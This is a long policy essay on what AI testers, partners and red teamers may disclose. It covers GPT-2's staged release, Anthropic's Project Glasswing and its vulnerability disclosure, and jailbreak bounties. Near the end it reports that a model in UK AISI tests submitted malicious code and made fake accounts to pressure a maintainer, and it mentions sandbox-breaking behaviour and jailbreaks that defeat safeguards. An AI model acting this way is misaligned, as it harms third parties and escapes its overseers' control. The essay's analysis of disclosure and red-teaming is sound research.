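Silence also depends on every tester keeping it. Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues (2019) note in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*, OpenAI's final report on GPT-2, that sharing a model with more partners makes it more likely to get out early through a hack or leak. If each tester independently has a 1% chance of leaking, the chance of at least one leak is about 4% with four testers and about 95% with 300, the size of the Sora artists' programme. Silence is therefore much better protection for a secret shared by four biologists than for one shared by hundreds of artists.

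GPT-2 gives some idea of how long a developer can hold something back. OpenAI began the staged release in February 2019 with a version with 124 million parameters, and kept back the largest, which had 1.5 billion. It feared that people would use the larger versions for fake news, impersonation and spam. OpenAI conceded in *Better language models and their implications* (2019) that some researchers could reproduce the work. It hoped to limit how many organisations did so at first, and to give the field more time to discuss the consequences.

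Two master's students at Brown University published a similar model that August, partly to show that it could be done. A student in Munich also reproduced GPT-2 and planned to publish his version, but changed his mind after talking to other researchers. OpenAI released the largest version in November, having gained about six months before the first public copy appeared. The barrier has since nearly disappeared. Willison (2024), in *GPT-2 five years later*, put the cost of training a model of this class from scratch at around $20.

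For part of those six months, the public already had a version of GPT-2 that was nearly as good as the larger ones. Sarah Kreps and Miles McCain of Cornell University, who worked with OpenAI as outside partners, had people judge news stories that GPT-2 had continued from the opening of a real *New York Times* article. Readers found stories from the 355-million-parameter version, which OpenAI released in May, credible about 66% of the time. They found stories from the two larger versions credible around 75% of the time, which was statistically similar to the rate for real *Times* articles. A propagandist using the public version in June 2019 would therefore have produced stories that readers found credible about nine percentage points less often.

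Using a smaller model was probably a bigger disadvantage than this for anyone who wanted to automate the work. Kreps and McCain had picked out the most readable stories, which hides how often a smaller model produces rubbish.

### Using the time

According to *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), OpenAI hoped to gain time to test GPT-2 for bias, prepare for misuse, and let society get used to such models. Solaiman estimates that substantial research on a model's social effects generally takes several weeks or months, and sometimes years. In many closed tests, outsiders get access only a few weeks before launch, so their silence gains only a few weeks, the low end of that range.

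Researchers used some of the time in 2019 to develop a defence, software that detects text written by GPT-2. OpenAI published a simple detector in May. In tests on the largest version of GPT-2, with the fewest limits on its word choice, the detector was right 74% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. In November, Solaiman and colleagues reported a better detector with an accuracy of about 95%, though under somewhat different conditions.

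Even a detector that is 95% accurate can be wrong about most of the posts it flags. In a forum with 10,000 posts, 100 of them written by a machine, a detector that is right about 95% of each kind would catch 95 of the machine's posts but also wrongly flag 495 written by people. OpenAI also acknowledged that a public detector helps people evade it, because they can keep changing their text until it passes.

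Detection research is another argument against keeping outputs secret. When OpenAI published its first detector, it also published about 250,000 samples for each version and setting of GPT-2, including the versions it was still withholding, so that more researchers could study detection, bias and misuse. Testers under a rule like Sora's, by contrast, can use the model but may not freely share its outputs.

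Delaying publication is most valuable when someone can use the time to repair the weakness. Shevlane and Dafoe compare several fields. A software company can often write a patch within weeks and send it to its users over the internet. By contrast, in 2003 a researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from an ordinary key to one of its doors, and locksmiths called him irresponsible. The only complete remedy was to replace the locks in each building with ones that have no master key.

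The wording that tricks a chatbot is closer to the software case. The developer runs the model on its own servers and can repair the safeguard for everyone at once. The public loses little if the wording stays secret until then, as long as the tester may say that the safeguard failed and how badly. People deciding whether to rely on the chatbot need to know that it can be tricked, but they don't need the exact words. However, the developer may block only that wording and leave the underlying weakness in place, so that a slightly different wording still works. The tester can check for this by testing again.

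Some dangerous biology is more like the locks. Shevlane and Dafoe note that there is still no vaccine against HIV, and if nobody can build a defence, publishing helps attackers more than defenders. The case for secrecy survives because the public loses almost nothing if it never reads why a particular virus experiment fails, provided it learns that the model could explain the failure. This half of the last premise is strong enough to justify secrecy, even though the other half seems to fail when there is no defence to build with the extra time. The right limit is to redact the detail permanently, and calling that a temporary embargo would be misleading.

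The minister's picture can deceive people because they habitually trust photographs. Shevlane and Dafoe discuss a similar fraud, in which criminals imitated a chief executive's voice over the telephone. Recognising people by their voices is a useful and deeply ingrained habit, and no company can update it the way it updates software. A few more weeks of silence from testers won't make people trust photographs less. The developer can use those weeks to improve its own filters, but it needs to see the picture to do this, and the tester can send it privately.

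The score gives no one anything to repair. Silence about it would leave companies that might face such a break-in with less time to prepare, and governments with less reason to help them. It would also reduce the pressure on the developer to fix anything.

### Warnings and advertisements

Sharing a model's output can warn people. Someone who has seen a convincing fake, labelled as one, has a better idea of what to expect than someone who has only read about it. OpenAI used outputs this way when it announced GPT-2, publishing several articles the model had written and saying that the public would have to become more sceptical of text online.

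However, publicly warning that a model could be misused also draws attention to that possibility. Solaiman and colleagues monitored forums with a history of spreading disinformation and organising hate movements, and found people discussing how to misuse GPT-2. They attributed the discussion, which had declined by mid-May, to press coverage of OpenAI's announcement. They judged that the people involved understood little about machine learning and had no real plans or means to carry out an attack.

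This example shows a mild attention hazard. It concerns publicity by a developer, which reaches far more people than one tester's post. OpenAI showed the public what Sora could do months before it allowed the artists to share their videos freely. After that, another realistic video revealed little about what the model could do, although its content might still have been harmful.

Warning the public about fake text can do harm even if nobody misuses the information. Shevlane and Dafoe are sceptical that researchers can simply "warn society", because people who have learned to doubt everything may also stop believing what is true. A few labelled examples and an estimate of how often the model succeeds are therefore more useful than an announcement that nothing can be trusted any more.

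Vague hints about a model's dangers can draw press coverage that attracts potential misusers, while giving researchers too little evidence to check the claim. The digital-rights group EFF criticised OpenAI in February 2019 for hinting at dangers without backing them up. The Gradient's *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model* described a flurry of articles about research that was becoming "too dangerous to release". Bostrom likewise warns that clumsy attempts to suppress something often backfire. His example is *Spycatcher*, a rather dull memoir that became a bestseller after the British government tried to ban it.

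### How little evidence there is

There is very little direct evidence that testers' publications have caused harm, or that they would have if developers had allowed more of them. The argument for silence is based mostly on reasoning about what might happen and on comparisons with biology and computer security.

The GPT-2 episode is the closest thing to a historical test, but its outcome has several possible explanations. When OpenAI released the largest version in November 2019, it had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far", and added that it could not be aware of all threats. The delay may have worked, GPT-2 may never have been very useful to criminals, or capable groups may have used it without boasting on public forums. Solaiman and colleagues acknowledge that states and sophisticated criminals are hard to monitor. The smaller versions were public for months without a visible wave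 of abuse, so it is more likely that GPT-2 was not very useful than that the delay worked, at least for ordinary vandals and spammers.

OpenAI restricted access to the model but not what testers could say about it. Anyone could download the 250,000 samples per setting, and the final report describes no harm that resulted from them. This is weak evidence that publishing outputs is safe, because the samples were mostly rambling text from a model far less capable than today's.

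OpenAI's account of GPT-3 concerns misuse by people who had access to the model. It describes no case in which a tester's publication gave them the idea or the means. Such cases may have gone unreported, because people who misuse a model have no reason to say where they learned how, and OpenAI wrote the account for a different purpose.

The lack of evidence on whether silence prevents misuse doesn't justify publishing every item. If a biology passage could contribute to an epidemic, it would be foolish to publish it and wait to see whether someone misuses it. But publishing a picture of a shop sign or a score on a coding test could do little harm, and withholding it certainly deprives the public of information, so the developer should have to show why silence is necessary.

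Developers could gather better evidence on whether publishing a trick leads to misuse. A company that runs a model on its own servers can search its records for a particular wording. It could count how many accounts tried that wording in the month before a tester published it and in the month after, and how many got a harmful answer. The case for keeping a trick secret until the developer fixes it would be much stronger if thousands of people copied it, and weaker if most of the attempts came from journalists and curious students.

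### Withholding by type of information

The argument holds for only some of what a tester learns, so a single rule for all of it will be too strict or too lax. In Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's post *What information should AI evaluators share?*, the Canadian AI Safety Institute proposes openness by default, with exceptions for certain kinds of material. Evaluators should state what their test was for, how they ran it, which model version and settings they used, how uncertain the result is, and whether they have a conflict of interest.

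The institute makes exceptions for dangerous test materials, such as detailed questions and answers about weapons or cyberattacks, and for what evaluators learn by attacking a model's safeguards. Evaluators should still explain how they created and checked secret questions, and can invent harmless examples to show what those questions are like.

It also advises evaluators to keep many ordinary test questions private, because developers may train later models on public questions, deliberately or by accident, and the models then score well without being more capable. This concern is unrelated to misuse and applies even to a test of school mathematics. It justifies withholding the questions but not the scores.

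How much evaluators reveal should depend on who is reading. Developers may need the full details of a vulnerability to fix it. Governments and other trusted bodies can receive sensitive material under suitable controls, and the public gets enough information to understand the result.

Under this scheme the tester would publish her score and how far off it might be. The institute gives the example of a model that answers 83 of 100 questions correctly. If evaluators repeated the test with similar questions, they should expect a score between 74% and 89%. A test with only ten stages is even less precise. The tester would send the chatbot wording to the developer and tell the public that the safeguard failed. Only vetted readers with a legitimate need would see the biology passage, while everyone else would learn that the model can solve practical problems in virology.

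The institute wrote for evaluators and does not discuss artists' pictures. A presumption of openness would let testers share most of them. The picture of the minister is an exception, because anyone can crop out a label marking it as fake. The tester could describe that picture in words, or publish it with a mark across the middle.

*International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, calls the Canadian post "a case for maximum transparency". This is generous, because the post tells evaluators to leave out of public reports every feature of their measures, procedures and questions that could assist malicious actors. Taken literally, that instruction covers a great deal, since almost any detail could assist someone slightly, and a developer could quote it to justify near-total silence.

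The governments' institutes have not settled what evaluators should share. UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* lists this as an open question, and adds that the tension is likely to matter less for capabilities that are not of concern. The four premises offer a stricter standard than "could assist". A developer that wants a tester to withhold information should be able to say who would gain from it, why they couldn't get it elsewhere, and what the developer will fix in the meantime, or why no fix is possible.

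## Models released only to vetted partners and governments

A closed test usually ends when the developer releases the model to the public. Since April 2026, though, Anthropic has released some models only to organisations it has vetted, because the models are unusually good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. These customers still resemble testers, since Anthropic learns from their use of a model that the public can't try.

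Vetted partners can also learn secrets about software other than the model they are testing, whereas the artists who tried Sora learned about Sora itself. For example, a bank using one of Anthropic's restricted models may discover a security flaw in a web browser, which matters to everyone who uses that browser.

### Project Glasswing

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and said it did not plan to make the model generally available. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes the programme that gave selected organisations access instead. Eleven outside partners joined at the launch, among them Apple, Google, Microsoft, the bank JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. They were to use the model for defence, by looking for flaws in their own systems and in open-source software,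 and by attacking their own systems to test their defences. Anthropic promised up to $100 million of free use.

By then the model had found thousands of zero-day vulnerabilities, which are flaws that the software's developers don't know about. One had survived for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security, and let an attacker crash any machine running it just by connecting to it. Another was in FFmpeg, which many other programs use to handle video. Automated tests had run the faulty line of code five million times without detecting the flaw. Willison (2026) wrote on launch day that Anthropic had restricted the model to give the software industry time to prepare.

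That time is limited. Anthropic attributes the model's hacking skills to its general ability to write and reason about code, so any company that builds a good enough coding model will probably have those skills too. In June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) predicted that many other companies would have comparable models within 6 to 12 months.

In the same announcement, Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare. It estimated that a major attack on most of its partners could affect more than 100 million people. NATO and the European Union's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, also received access, according to a *Financial Times* report cited in SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026).

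### What partners may publish

At first, partners had to keep what they found inside the programme. Anthropic said the participants had pushed for this themselves because they worried about exposing sensitive findings and being targeted by attackers if their membership became known (Quartz, 2026). These are good reasons to hide an unfixed flaw and a list of members, but they don't justify withholding a warning from another company that runs the same faulty software.

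Josh Gottheimer, a Democratic congressman from New Jersey, argued in a May letter to Anthropic's chief executive that no contract should stop an organisation from warning others about urgent risks. Computing's *Anthropic softens restrictions on Mythos vulnerability reporting* describes wider criticism that the rules could leave smaller organisations exposed to attack.

Anthropic changed the terms that month to let partners reveal that they take part and decide for themselves whether to share findings, tools, working practices and code. The Next Web's *Project Glasswing partners can now share Mythos findings beyond the programme* lists security teams at other companies, regulators, open-source maintainers, the media and the public among the permitted recipients. Partners still have to follow coordinated disclosure norms and withhold details that would help an attacker.

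The new terms are much less restrictive than the approval rule for Sora's artists, because partners can publish a warning without Anthropic reading it first. Taken literally, the terms would also let a partner publish a finding that Mythos is worse than advertised, though the debate in May was about software flaws, not reviews of the model.

### One flaw, from discovery to publication

wolfSSL is an open-source library of cryptographic functions that programmers build into their products, and billions of devices use it. Among other things, it checks certificates. When a phone connects to a bank, the bank's server presents a certificate with a digital signature, and the phone checks the signature to make sure it has reached the real bank.

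While scanning more than 1,000 open-source projects for Anthropic, Mythos Preview found a mistake in this check. It also built a working attack, or exploit, that forged certificates. An attacker could have used it to run a fake banking site that looked legitimate to visitors.

Someone then has to confirm that a flaw like this is real. Anthropic normally sends the model's findings to one of six outside security firms, which reproduces the problem, rates its severity and writes a report for the software's maintainers. Sometimes Anthropic's own staff check the findings. Anthropic says a researcher reproduced one Firefox bug on a separate virtual machine, two colleagues confirmed it, and the team sent a report to Mozilla, which makes Firefox, with a fix written by Claude. By then, Claude had found fifty more inputs that crashed the browser.

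The report goes to the maintainers privately. Anthropic publishes a hash to show that it has a finding without revealing it. The hash is a string of characters computed from the finding's details, and nobody can work backwards from it to the flaw. Once Anthropic publishes the details, anyone can recompute the hash and confirm that Anthropic has not changed the finding since posting the hash. A matching hash does not prove that the flaw is serious. The date beside each hash comes from Anthropic's own records and may be earlier than the day the hash appeared.

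The wolfSSL maintainers had released a patch by 22 May. A patch protects only the people who install it, so Anthropic's practice at the time was to wait about 45 more days before publishing full details. Anthropic announced straight away what the flaw had allowed and left the technical analysis for later. This order seems sensible because it told users why they needed the update without giving attackers instructions. However, wolfSSL is open source, so a skilled attacker could have studied the patch.

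The flaw is now listed as CVE-2026-5194 in the security industry's public catalogue of vulnerabilities. Anthropic (2026) lists it as critical on a dashboard of its disclosures, under a title that describes it as having allowed forged certificates for any host. The dashboard also lists about a dozen other wolfSSL flaws.

Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* sets a deadline after which Anthropic will publish a flaw even if maintainers have not fixed it. The deadline is 90 days for flaws Anthropic reports in 2026. From 1 January 2027, it drops to 30 days for critical and high-severity flaws and 45 days for the rest. Maintainers who are making progress can ask for another 14 days. If attackers are already using the flaw, the target falls to seven days.

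If attackers will soon have models that find the same flaws, shorter deadlines make sense, but they are hard on volunteers. Some maintainers have asked Anthropic to slow down because they can't keep up with its reports. In its policy, Anthropic promises to agree on a manageable pace with each project, and I expect that promise to matter more than the deadline.

### Finding flaws faster than people can fix them

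Anthropic had promised to report publicly on the programme within 90 days. It did so after 45, on 22 May, in a second post titled *Project Glasswing* (2026). By then, the partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. The report gave totals and a few examples, because Anthropic judged that a full account would put users at risk while so many flaws remained unfixed.

Its later figures for open-source software show where the work stalls. They cover flaws of every severity, including some found by Claude models other than Mythos.

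| Stage | Findings by 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|
| Candidates found by the models | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Patched | 629 |

Maintainers had patched about one in eight of the flaws Anthropic reported. The true share may be higher because 3,225 of the reports went out without an outside firm's check and may include false alarms, and because some maintainers fix flaws without announcing it.

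The models are better at spotting a flaw than at judging how serious it is. The May report covers 1,752 findings that Mythos rated high or critical and people later reviewed. About 91% were real, but only 62% deserved the rating. At that rate, the model's own count of serious flaws would need to be reduced by more than a third.

These numbers matter to the argument for partner-only access, which is that defenders can repair their software before attackers get a similar model. Like testers' silence, the delay helps only if people use it to fix problems. Some defenders clearly have. Mozilla fixed 271 vulnerabilities in a single version of Firefox while testing Mythos Preview, more than ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with an older Claude model. One release from the security company Palo Alto Networks contained over five times as many patches as usual.

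Companies that own their code and pay people to maintain it can use a head start to fix it fairly quickly, but volunteers often can't. Anthropic has given $4 million to open-source security organisations, and in August it announced a $35 million fund for the same purpose. However, the fund consists of credits for using Claude, which can help maintainers write patches but don't pay anyone to review those patches.

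Searching for flaws also creates a risk, because Anthropic and its partners now hold records of thousands of real flaws that nobody has repaired. A thief who stole those records would not need Mythos to find the flaws. This is a strong reason to keep the details secret and to avoid finding flaws much faster than people can repair them.

### Restricting skills instead of models

In June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to vetted users. They are the same model, but Fable has extra safeguards that pass many questions about cybersecurity and biology to a less capable model. OpenAI had already offered vetted security researchers a version of GPT-5.5 with fewer safeguards, according to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026).

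In September, OpenAI similarly released GPT-6 Astra fairly widely but kept its strongest cyber capabilities for a small group of testers.

Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program has had three levels of access since 6 October. According to Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026), individuals can apply only for the lowest, Defense Access, which covers work such as analysing malicious software and confirming that a flaw is real. Red Team Access is for organisations whose staff attack systems with the owner's permission, and includes writing exploits. Specialized Access, the highest level, is for testing systems such as power grids and interbank transfers, and the US government helps review every application. Members of Glasswing move to this level.

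Anthropic's own tests show why safeguards now matter more than the choice of model. One test measures how many of 1,829 already published vulnerabilities a model can find again. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* reports a score of 78.3% for Mythos 5.1, which only vetted organisations could use. Opus 5.5, which Anthropic sells much more widely, scored 81.3% when Anthropic switched off its safeguards. The public therefore already has access to a model with comparable skills, but its safeguards prevent people from using them.

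This allows wider access, but it also means a jailbreak of a public model could undo much of the restriction. Anthropic has acknowledged that no developer can currently make a model perfectly resistant to jailbreaks.

### When a government chooses the customers

In June, the US government barred Anthropic from giving foreign nationals access to Mythos 5 or Fable 5 because it feared that people could get around the safeguards. Anthropic switched off both models worldwide in response. Two weeks later, the Commerce Department let it restore Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners", according to *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (Wingrove and Metz, 2026). Fable 5, the version with more safeguards, stayed unavailable for the time being.

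GovConWire relayed a report that even parts of the National Security Agency, the US electronic intelligence service, lost access to Mythos 5 because of the order.

At the administration's request, OpenAI began a limited preview of GPT-5.6 Sol that month for about 20 customers the government had approved, but it objected to this becoming a lasting arrangement. Anthropic had complained that applying the standard behind the export order to every company would halt the release of new frontier models.

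Anthropic's complaint is right if the standard is that a model must have no jailbreaks. A government could reasonably set a lower standard, based on how hard a jailbreak is to find and how much dangerous help the model gives once jailbroken. But Wingrove and Metz found it unclear what Anthropic had done to satisfy the Commerce Department. Unless the standard is public, other developers can't prepare to meet it, and outsiders can't tell whether officials are applying it fairly. A short statement of the test and the result would solve much of this problem without revealing the jailbreak.

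### Government institutes as testers

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested many models before release and published some of its findings. It reported that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both of its cyber ranges, which simulate multi-step attacks. That result helps the public judge Anthropic's claims without revealing the steps of the attacks.

AISI has also disclosed a failure in its own testing. In an October post, AISI (2026), the institute explained that models had taken unauthorised actions against real people during its cybersecurity tests that summer. In the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept it. The institute found no real-world harm. It released an incident report, described how it had improved its security and examined why the model had behaved this way. A developer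 might have preferred less publicity for its model, so the episode is a good argument for testers who are independent of developers.

Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 on 1 September without first giving AISI access, although it had given access to similar American organisations. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* describes this as the first time AISI had been left out of pre-release testing of an Anthropic model. British officials reportedly saw it as part of a "wider protectionist shift". The government pointed out in reply that AISI had just tested GPT-6 Astra before its public release.

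Later that month the institute reportedly missed three more models, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* relayed a Politico report that the White House had asked both companies to let American authorities test the models before sharing them abroad. A senior US official called this the policy for every new frontier model. Neither company had confirmed the request when ITPro published. AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, told a parliamentary committee that Anthropic had said nobody outside the United States had access to Mythos 5.1 at its release.

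Testing in sequence would be reasonable if American officials finished early enough for others to test before release. If they don't, everyone else will have to rely on one government's findings. That would be a loss, because the CAISI agreements allow classified tests, whose results the public may never see.

The exclusion did not last. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced the next pair of models on 9 November. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reported that AISI, METR and Frontier Design had tested the underlying model before release. But AISI's access still depends on the willingness of the developers and, apparently, of the US government.

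### Do the insiders gain too much?

Selective access lets AI companies influence which cybersecurity companies succeed. Axios reported in June that organisations had spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access to Mythos Preview. A security company with the model can offer customers something that rivals without it can't, however skilled their staff. Anthropic also benefits because it can sell the model while telling the public that it is too dangerous to release.

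The best argument for giving large software makers access first is that their repairs protect everyone who uses their software. If Mozilla fixes a hole in Firefox, a dental practice that uses the browser is safer after the next update. A thousand dental practices given Mythos would mostly have found the same hole. But these repairs don't protect software that an organisation writes for itself, and protection comes slowly when the flaw is in a volunteer project.

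Suppose a small water company wrote the program that controls its pumps. In April 2026 the company could not use Mythos, and a partner that found a flaw in a component of the program could not warn the company until May. In August Anthropic let business customers scan their own code with Mythos 5, as Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) explains. Since October the company has also been able to apply for Defense Access, and Anthropic aims to decide on applications within two days.

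Anthropic has therefore answered much of the objection. The Next Web was right in May that letting partners share findings left the basic inequality in place, because partners still saw the flaws first. Wider access has since reduced that inequality, but the water company still started four months after the big banks and technology firms began their repairs. If those repairs make the large firms harder to attack, criminals may well turn to the small ones.

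### Can outsiders check the danger?

People who can't use a model have to rely on others to tell them how dangerous it is. In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, Schneier (2026) complained in June that almost none of the flaws had been patched, that something about the data looked "fishy", and that Anthropic was asking for trust instead of releasing details. The security company VulnCheck found that the public dashboard had not changed for nearly three weeks. Anthropic had also not disclosed ten findings that were past the 90-day deadline.

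People repair flaws slowly, so the low number of patches is less suspicious than it looks. Anthropic has also updated the dashboard since June, and it now identifies dozens of flaws in well-known programs. Anyone with the skill can check the faulty code to see whether a flaw was real. These specific examples are much better evidence than a total, because a company can't easily invent a mistake in someone else's software.

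Published flaws don't show how much more dangerous Mythos is than other models. Anthropic says that generally available models can already find large numbers of flaws. To measure the difference, someone would have to give several models the same code, computing budget and amount of human help. Mythos Preview ranks first at writing exploits on two academic benchmarks, but Anthropic supported the development of both. AISI's tests are more independent, which is another reason its exclusion in September mattered.

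Secrecy about tests can also make a model sound more dangerous than it is. GovConWire reported Senator Mark Warner's remark that the NSA's director had described Mythos breaking into classified systems. Many people speculated about a real intrusion. An official later explained that the agency had been testing its own networks with permission, which could have been disclosed at the start without revealing any secrets.

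### Can access stay within the group?

The risk of a leak grows with the number of users, and by June about 200 firms had access through Glasswing. To reduce this risk, Anthropic limits who can use the model within each organisation and monitors what they do with it. Red Team Access allows up to 75 users and Specialized Access up to 25. Both require background checks, company-controlled devices and phishing-resistant logins. Anthropic normally keeps records of use to check for misuse, although some customers are exempt.

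These are sensible precautions, but the organisation itself attests that it meets the security conditions, and a careless firm might attest wrongly without meaning to deceive anyone. Monitoring is a useful second defence because Anthropic can cut off a suspicious account, but Anthropic can't recover an exploit that a thief has already copied.

Anthropic has also tried giving customers the results without direct access to the model. In its August programme, Mythos runs in the background of a security product, and the user sees only a list of flaws, a suggested patch or an alert. Users cannot ask it to write an attack, which removes much of the risk, but a list of flaws is itself useful to an attacker. Anthropic intends the scans for code that the customer owns, yet anyone can copy an open-source project into a private folder. Unless Anthropic checks where the code came from, a dishonest customer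 could use the product to find flaws in software that other people rely on.

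## Reporting a flaw in the model

Testers sometimes find a fault in the AI model itself. A chatbot may explain how to grow a dangerous virus although its safeguards should prevent this, or an agent, a model that carries out tasks on a computer, may delete files nobody asked it to touch. The agreements a tester has signed mostly determine whom she may tell. A participant in a private bounty may have to keep quiet even after the developer has fixed the fault. A researcher who signed no such agreement is free to disclose the fault, but she can lose her account for testing the model.

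### Private report, repair, publication

Coordinated disclosure gives a software maker a reason to hurry, because the finder of a flaw will eventually publish it. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a study of how people report flaws in AI systems, cites research which found that disclosure greatly speeds up companies' patches. The practice is now partly law. US civilian agencies must have a policy for receiving reports of flaws, and the EU requires the same of software manufacturers.

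AI companies follow this practice for ordinary security holes. In *OpenAI tightens AI safety rules as Claude exposes flaws in its systems*, Rai describes how the start-up Hacktron AI used Anthropic's Claude to break into OpenAI's systems under OpenAI's own bounty programme. A hole in the software behind OpenAI's community forum gave the researchers login tokens that also worked elsewhere. They reached an employee's ChatGPT account and a private code repository. They submitted a proposed change to the repository to prove they had access, and left sensitive information alone. OpenAI fixed the holes, and the *Wall Street Journal* reported the story.

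There is no settled routine for reporting flaws in AI models. Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* (2024) reports remarks made at an October 2024 workshop by Nicholas Carlini, a Google DeepMind researcher who used to test software security. He said that security testers have rules about whom to tell and when, but that his own procedure for AI flaws was to write a paper and put it online. He did not know whom he should warn if a flaw in one company's model also affected every business that had built a product on it.

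### How models differ from software

A repair to a model is harder to judge than a software patch, which usually either closes a hole or doesn't, because a model's answers vary from one attempt to the next. If a jailbreak works seven times in ten before a repair and once in fifty afterwards, people can reasonably disagree about whether the developer has fixed it. In its public safety bounty, OpenAI (2026) deals with this by paying for an attack that hijacks someone's agent only if the attack works at least half the time. For harms outside its listed categories, it considers reports that come with "actionable, discrete remediation steps". This requirement spares OpenAI many reports it can do little about, but it also excludes faults with no neat repair, such as a tendency to draw nurses as women.

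Outsiders also have difficulty checking a repair. Anyone can inspect a patch to open-source software, but a developer can change a model on its own servers without users noticing. The finder may then be unable to reproduce the original fault or tell whether the developer removed its cause.

A flaw may affect several developers' models, because some attacks that work on one model also work on others. Longpre and colleagues report that researchers repeatedly asked them where to report such flaws. Often the researchers had to fill in several companies' forms, each requiring different information. There was little evidence that developers passed reports on to competitors, so a researcher who tells only one company may leave the others' models exposed.

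Some flaws consist of harmful content, and people disagree about what counts as harmful. Nearly everyone agrees that a crashing program is faulty, but a cruel joke may be a failure to one user and what another asked for. Companies tend to send complaints about content through separate channels. Google's bounty for AI flaws accepts three of the four kinds of prompt attack it defines and directs content violations elsewhere. OpenAI's policy for assigning vulnerabilities numbers in the security industry's public catalogue excludes jailbreaks and made-up answers.

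In the worst cases, the evidence of a flaw is itself illegal. If an image generator produces sexual pictures of a child, a tester may commit a crime by keeping one or sending it to the developer as proof. Few of the 12 reporting systems that Longpre and colleagues surveyed give any guidance on this.

### The private jailbreak bounties

OpenAI's public safety bounty, which opened in March 2026, covers some misbehaviour by the model itself. For example, a tester can report a harmful action by an agent if she can show that the harm is plausible and material. The bounty excludes jailbreaks, which OpenAI leaves to private campaigns.

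Those campaigns began in July 2025, when OpenAI (2025) offered $25,000 for the first single prompt that got a model to answer ten biology and chemistry questions. It offered $10,000 to the first team that managed all ten with several prompts. OpenAI (2025) repeated the offer for GPT-5 that August, adding the condition that the prompt must not trigger moderation. OpenAI cut the number of questions to five for the GPT-5.5 round in April 2026, and the permanent programme followed in July.

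Anthropic has invited selected researchers to look for universal jailbreaks since August 2024. *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* (Anthropic, 2025) announced a round that offered participants up to $25,000 for defeating safeguards Anthropic had not yet deployed publicly. That round was a fully closed test. The current programme mostly covers safeguards already in use, and participants get free access to a copy of the latest model to attack. The terms below come from OpenAI's announcements of April and July 2026 and from Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026).

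| | OpenAI's biology bounty | Anthropic's model safety bounty |
|---|---|---|
| Who may enter | Vetted red teamers by invitation, and applicants OpenAI accepts | Applicants Anthropic accepts |
| Top reward | $50,000 for a universal jailbreak | $35,000 for each new universal jailbreak |
| What participants must keep secret | All prompts, answers, findings and communications (April terms) | Jailbreaks, test questions, details of the safeguards and models, other participants' names |
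| What they may reveal | No exceptions listed | That the programme exists and that they take part in it |
| When secrecy ends | No date given | No date given; Anthropic may consent to disclosure |

In the July announcement, OpenAI says only that participants will sign an NDA, so the list in the table is the one it published in April. Both earlier rounds had the same list.

Neither company promises that participants may speak once the safeguard works. Anthropic explicitly requires them to get its consent before disclosing any jailbreak, even a "resolved" one. Anthropic may itself publish whatever participants submit, without further obligation to them, so the public may still learn of a jailbreak if Anthropic decides to disclose it.

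OpenAI gives itself more freedom to disclose flaws in other companies' software than it gives testers who find flaws in its models. Its *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* allows it, in certain circumstances, to publish a flaw without the vendor's consent. OpenAI has good reason to want this freedom, because a vendor could otherwise ignore its reports indefinitely. Bounty participants face the same problem if OpenAI doesn't fix a jailbreak they report.

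Finding a jailbreak also pays less than finding a serious security flaw in OpenAI's computer systems. OpenAI now offers up to $172,000 for exceptional critical findings (Pogorelec, 2026, *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses*), more than three times the reward for defeating its biology safeguards. The amounts needn't match, since the work differs, but it is hard to argue that the lower payment compensates participants for the stricter confidentiality rules.

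### Researchers with no agreement

Most people who find flaws in a released model have never signed an NDA, but they have accepted the terms of service that come with an account. Those terms often forbid the behaviour a safety researcher needs to study.

*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of an artist who investigated the image generator Midjourney and found what he and a co-author called a "visual plagiarism problem". Midjourney repeatedly suspended his account without warning or explanation. He lost money each time because Midjourney gave no refunds, and its blocks on credit cards and email addresses made it hard to open a new account. Longpre and colleagues also knew of account suspensions by OpenAI, Anthropic and Inflection during public-interest research, but withheld most details to protect the researchers.

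A company could also sue. In the United States, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act allows lawsuits over unauthorised access to a computer, and a section of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act covers people who get around technical protections. Companies and officials have threatened security researchers over their work on ordinary software. It is unclear how far these laws apply to someone who only types an unusual request into a chatbot, and a graduate student can't easily afford to test the question in court.

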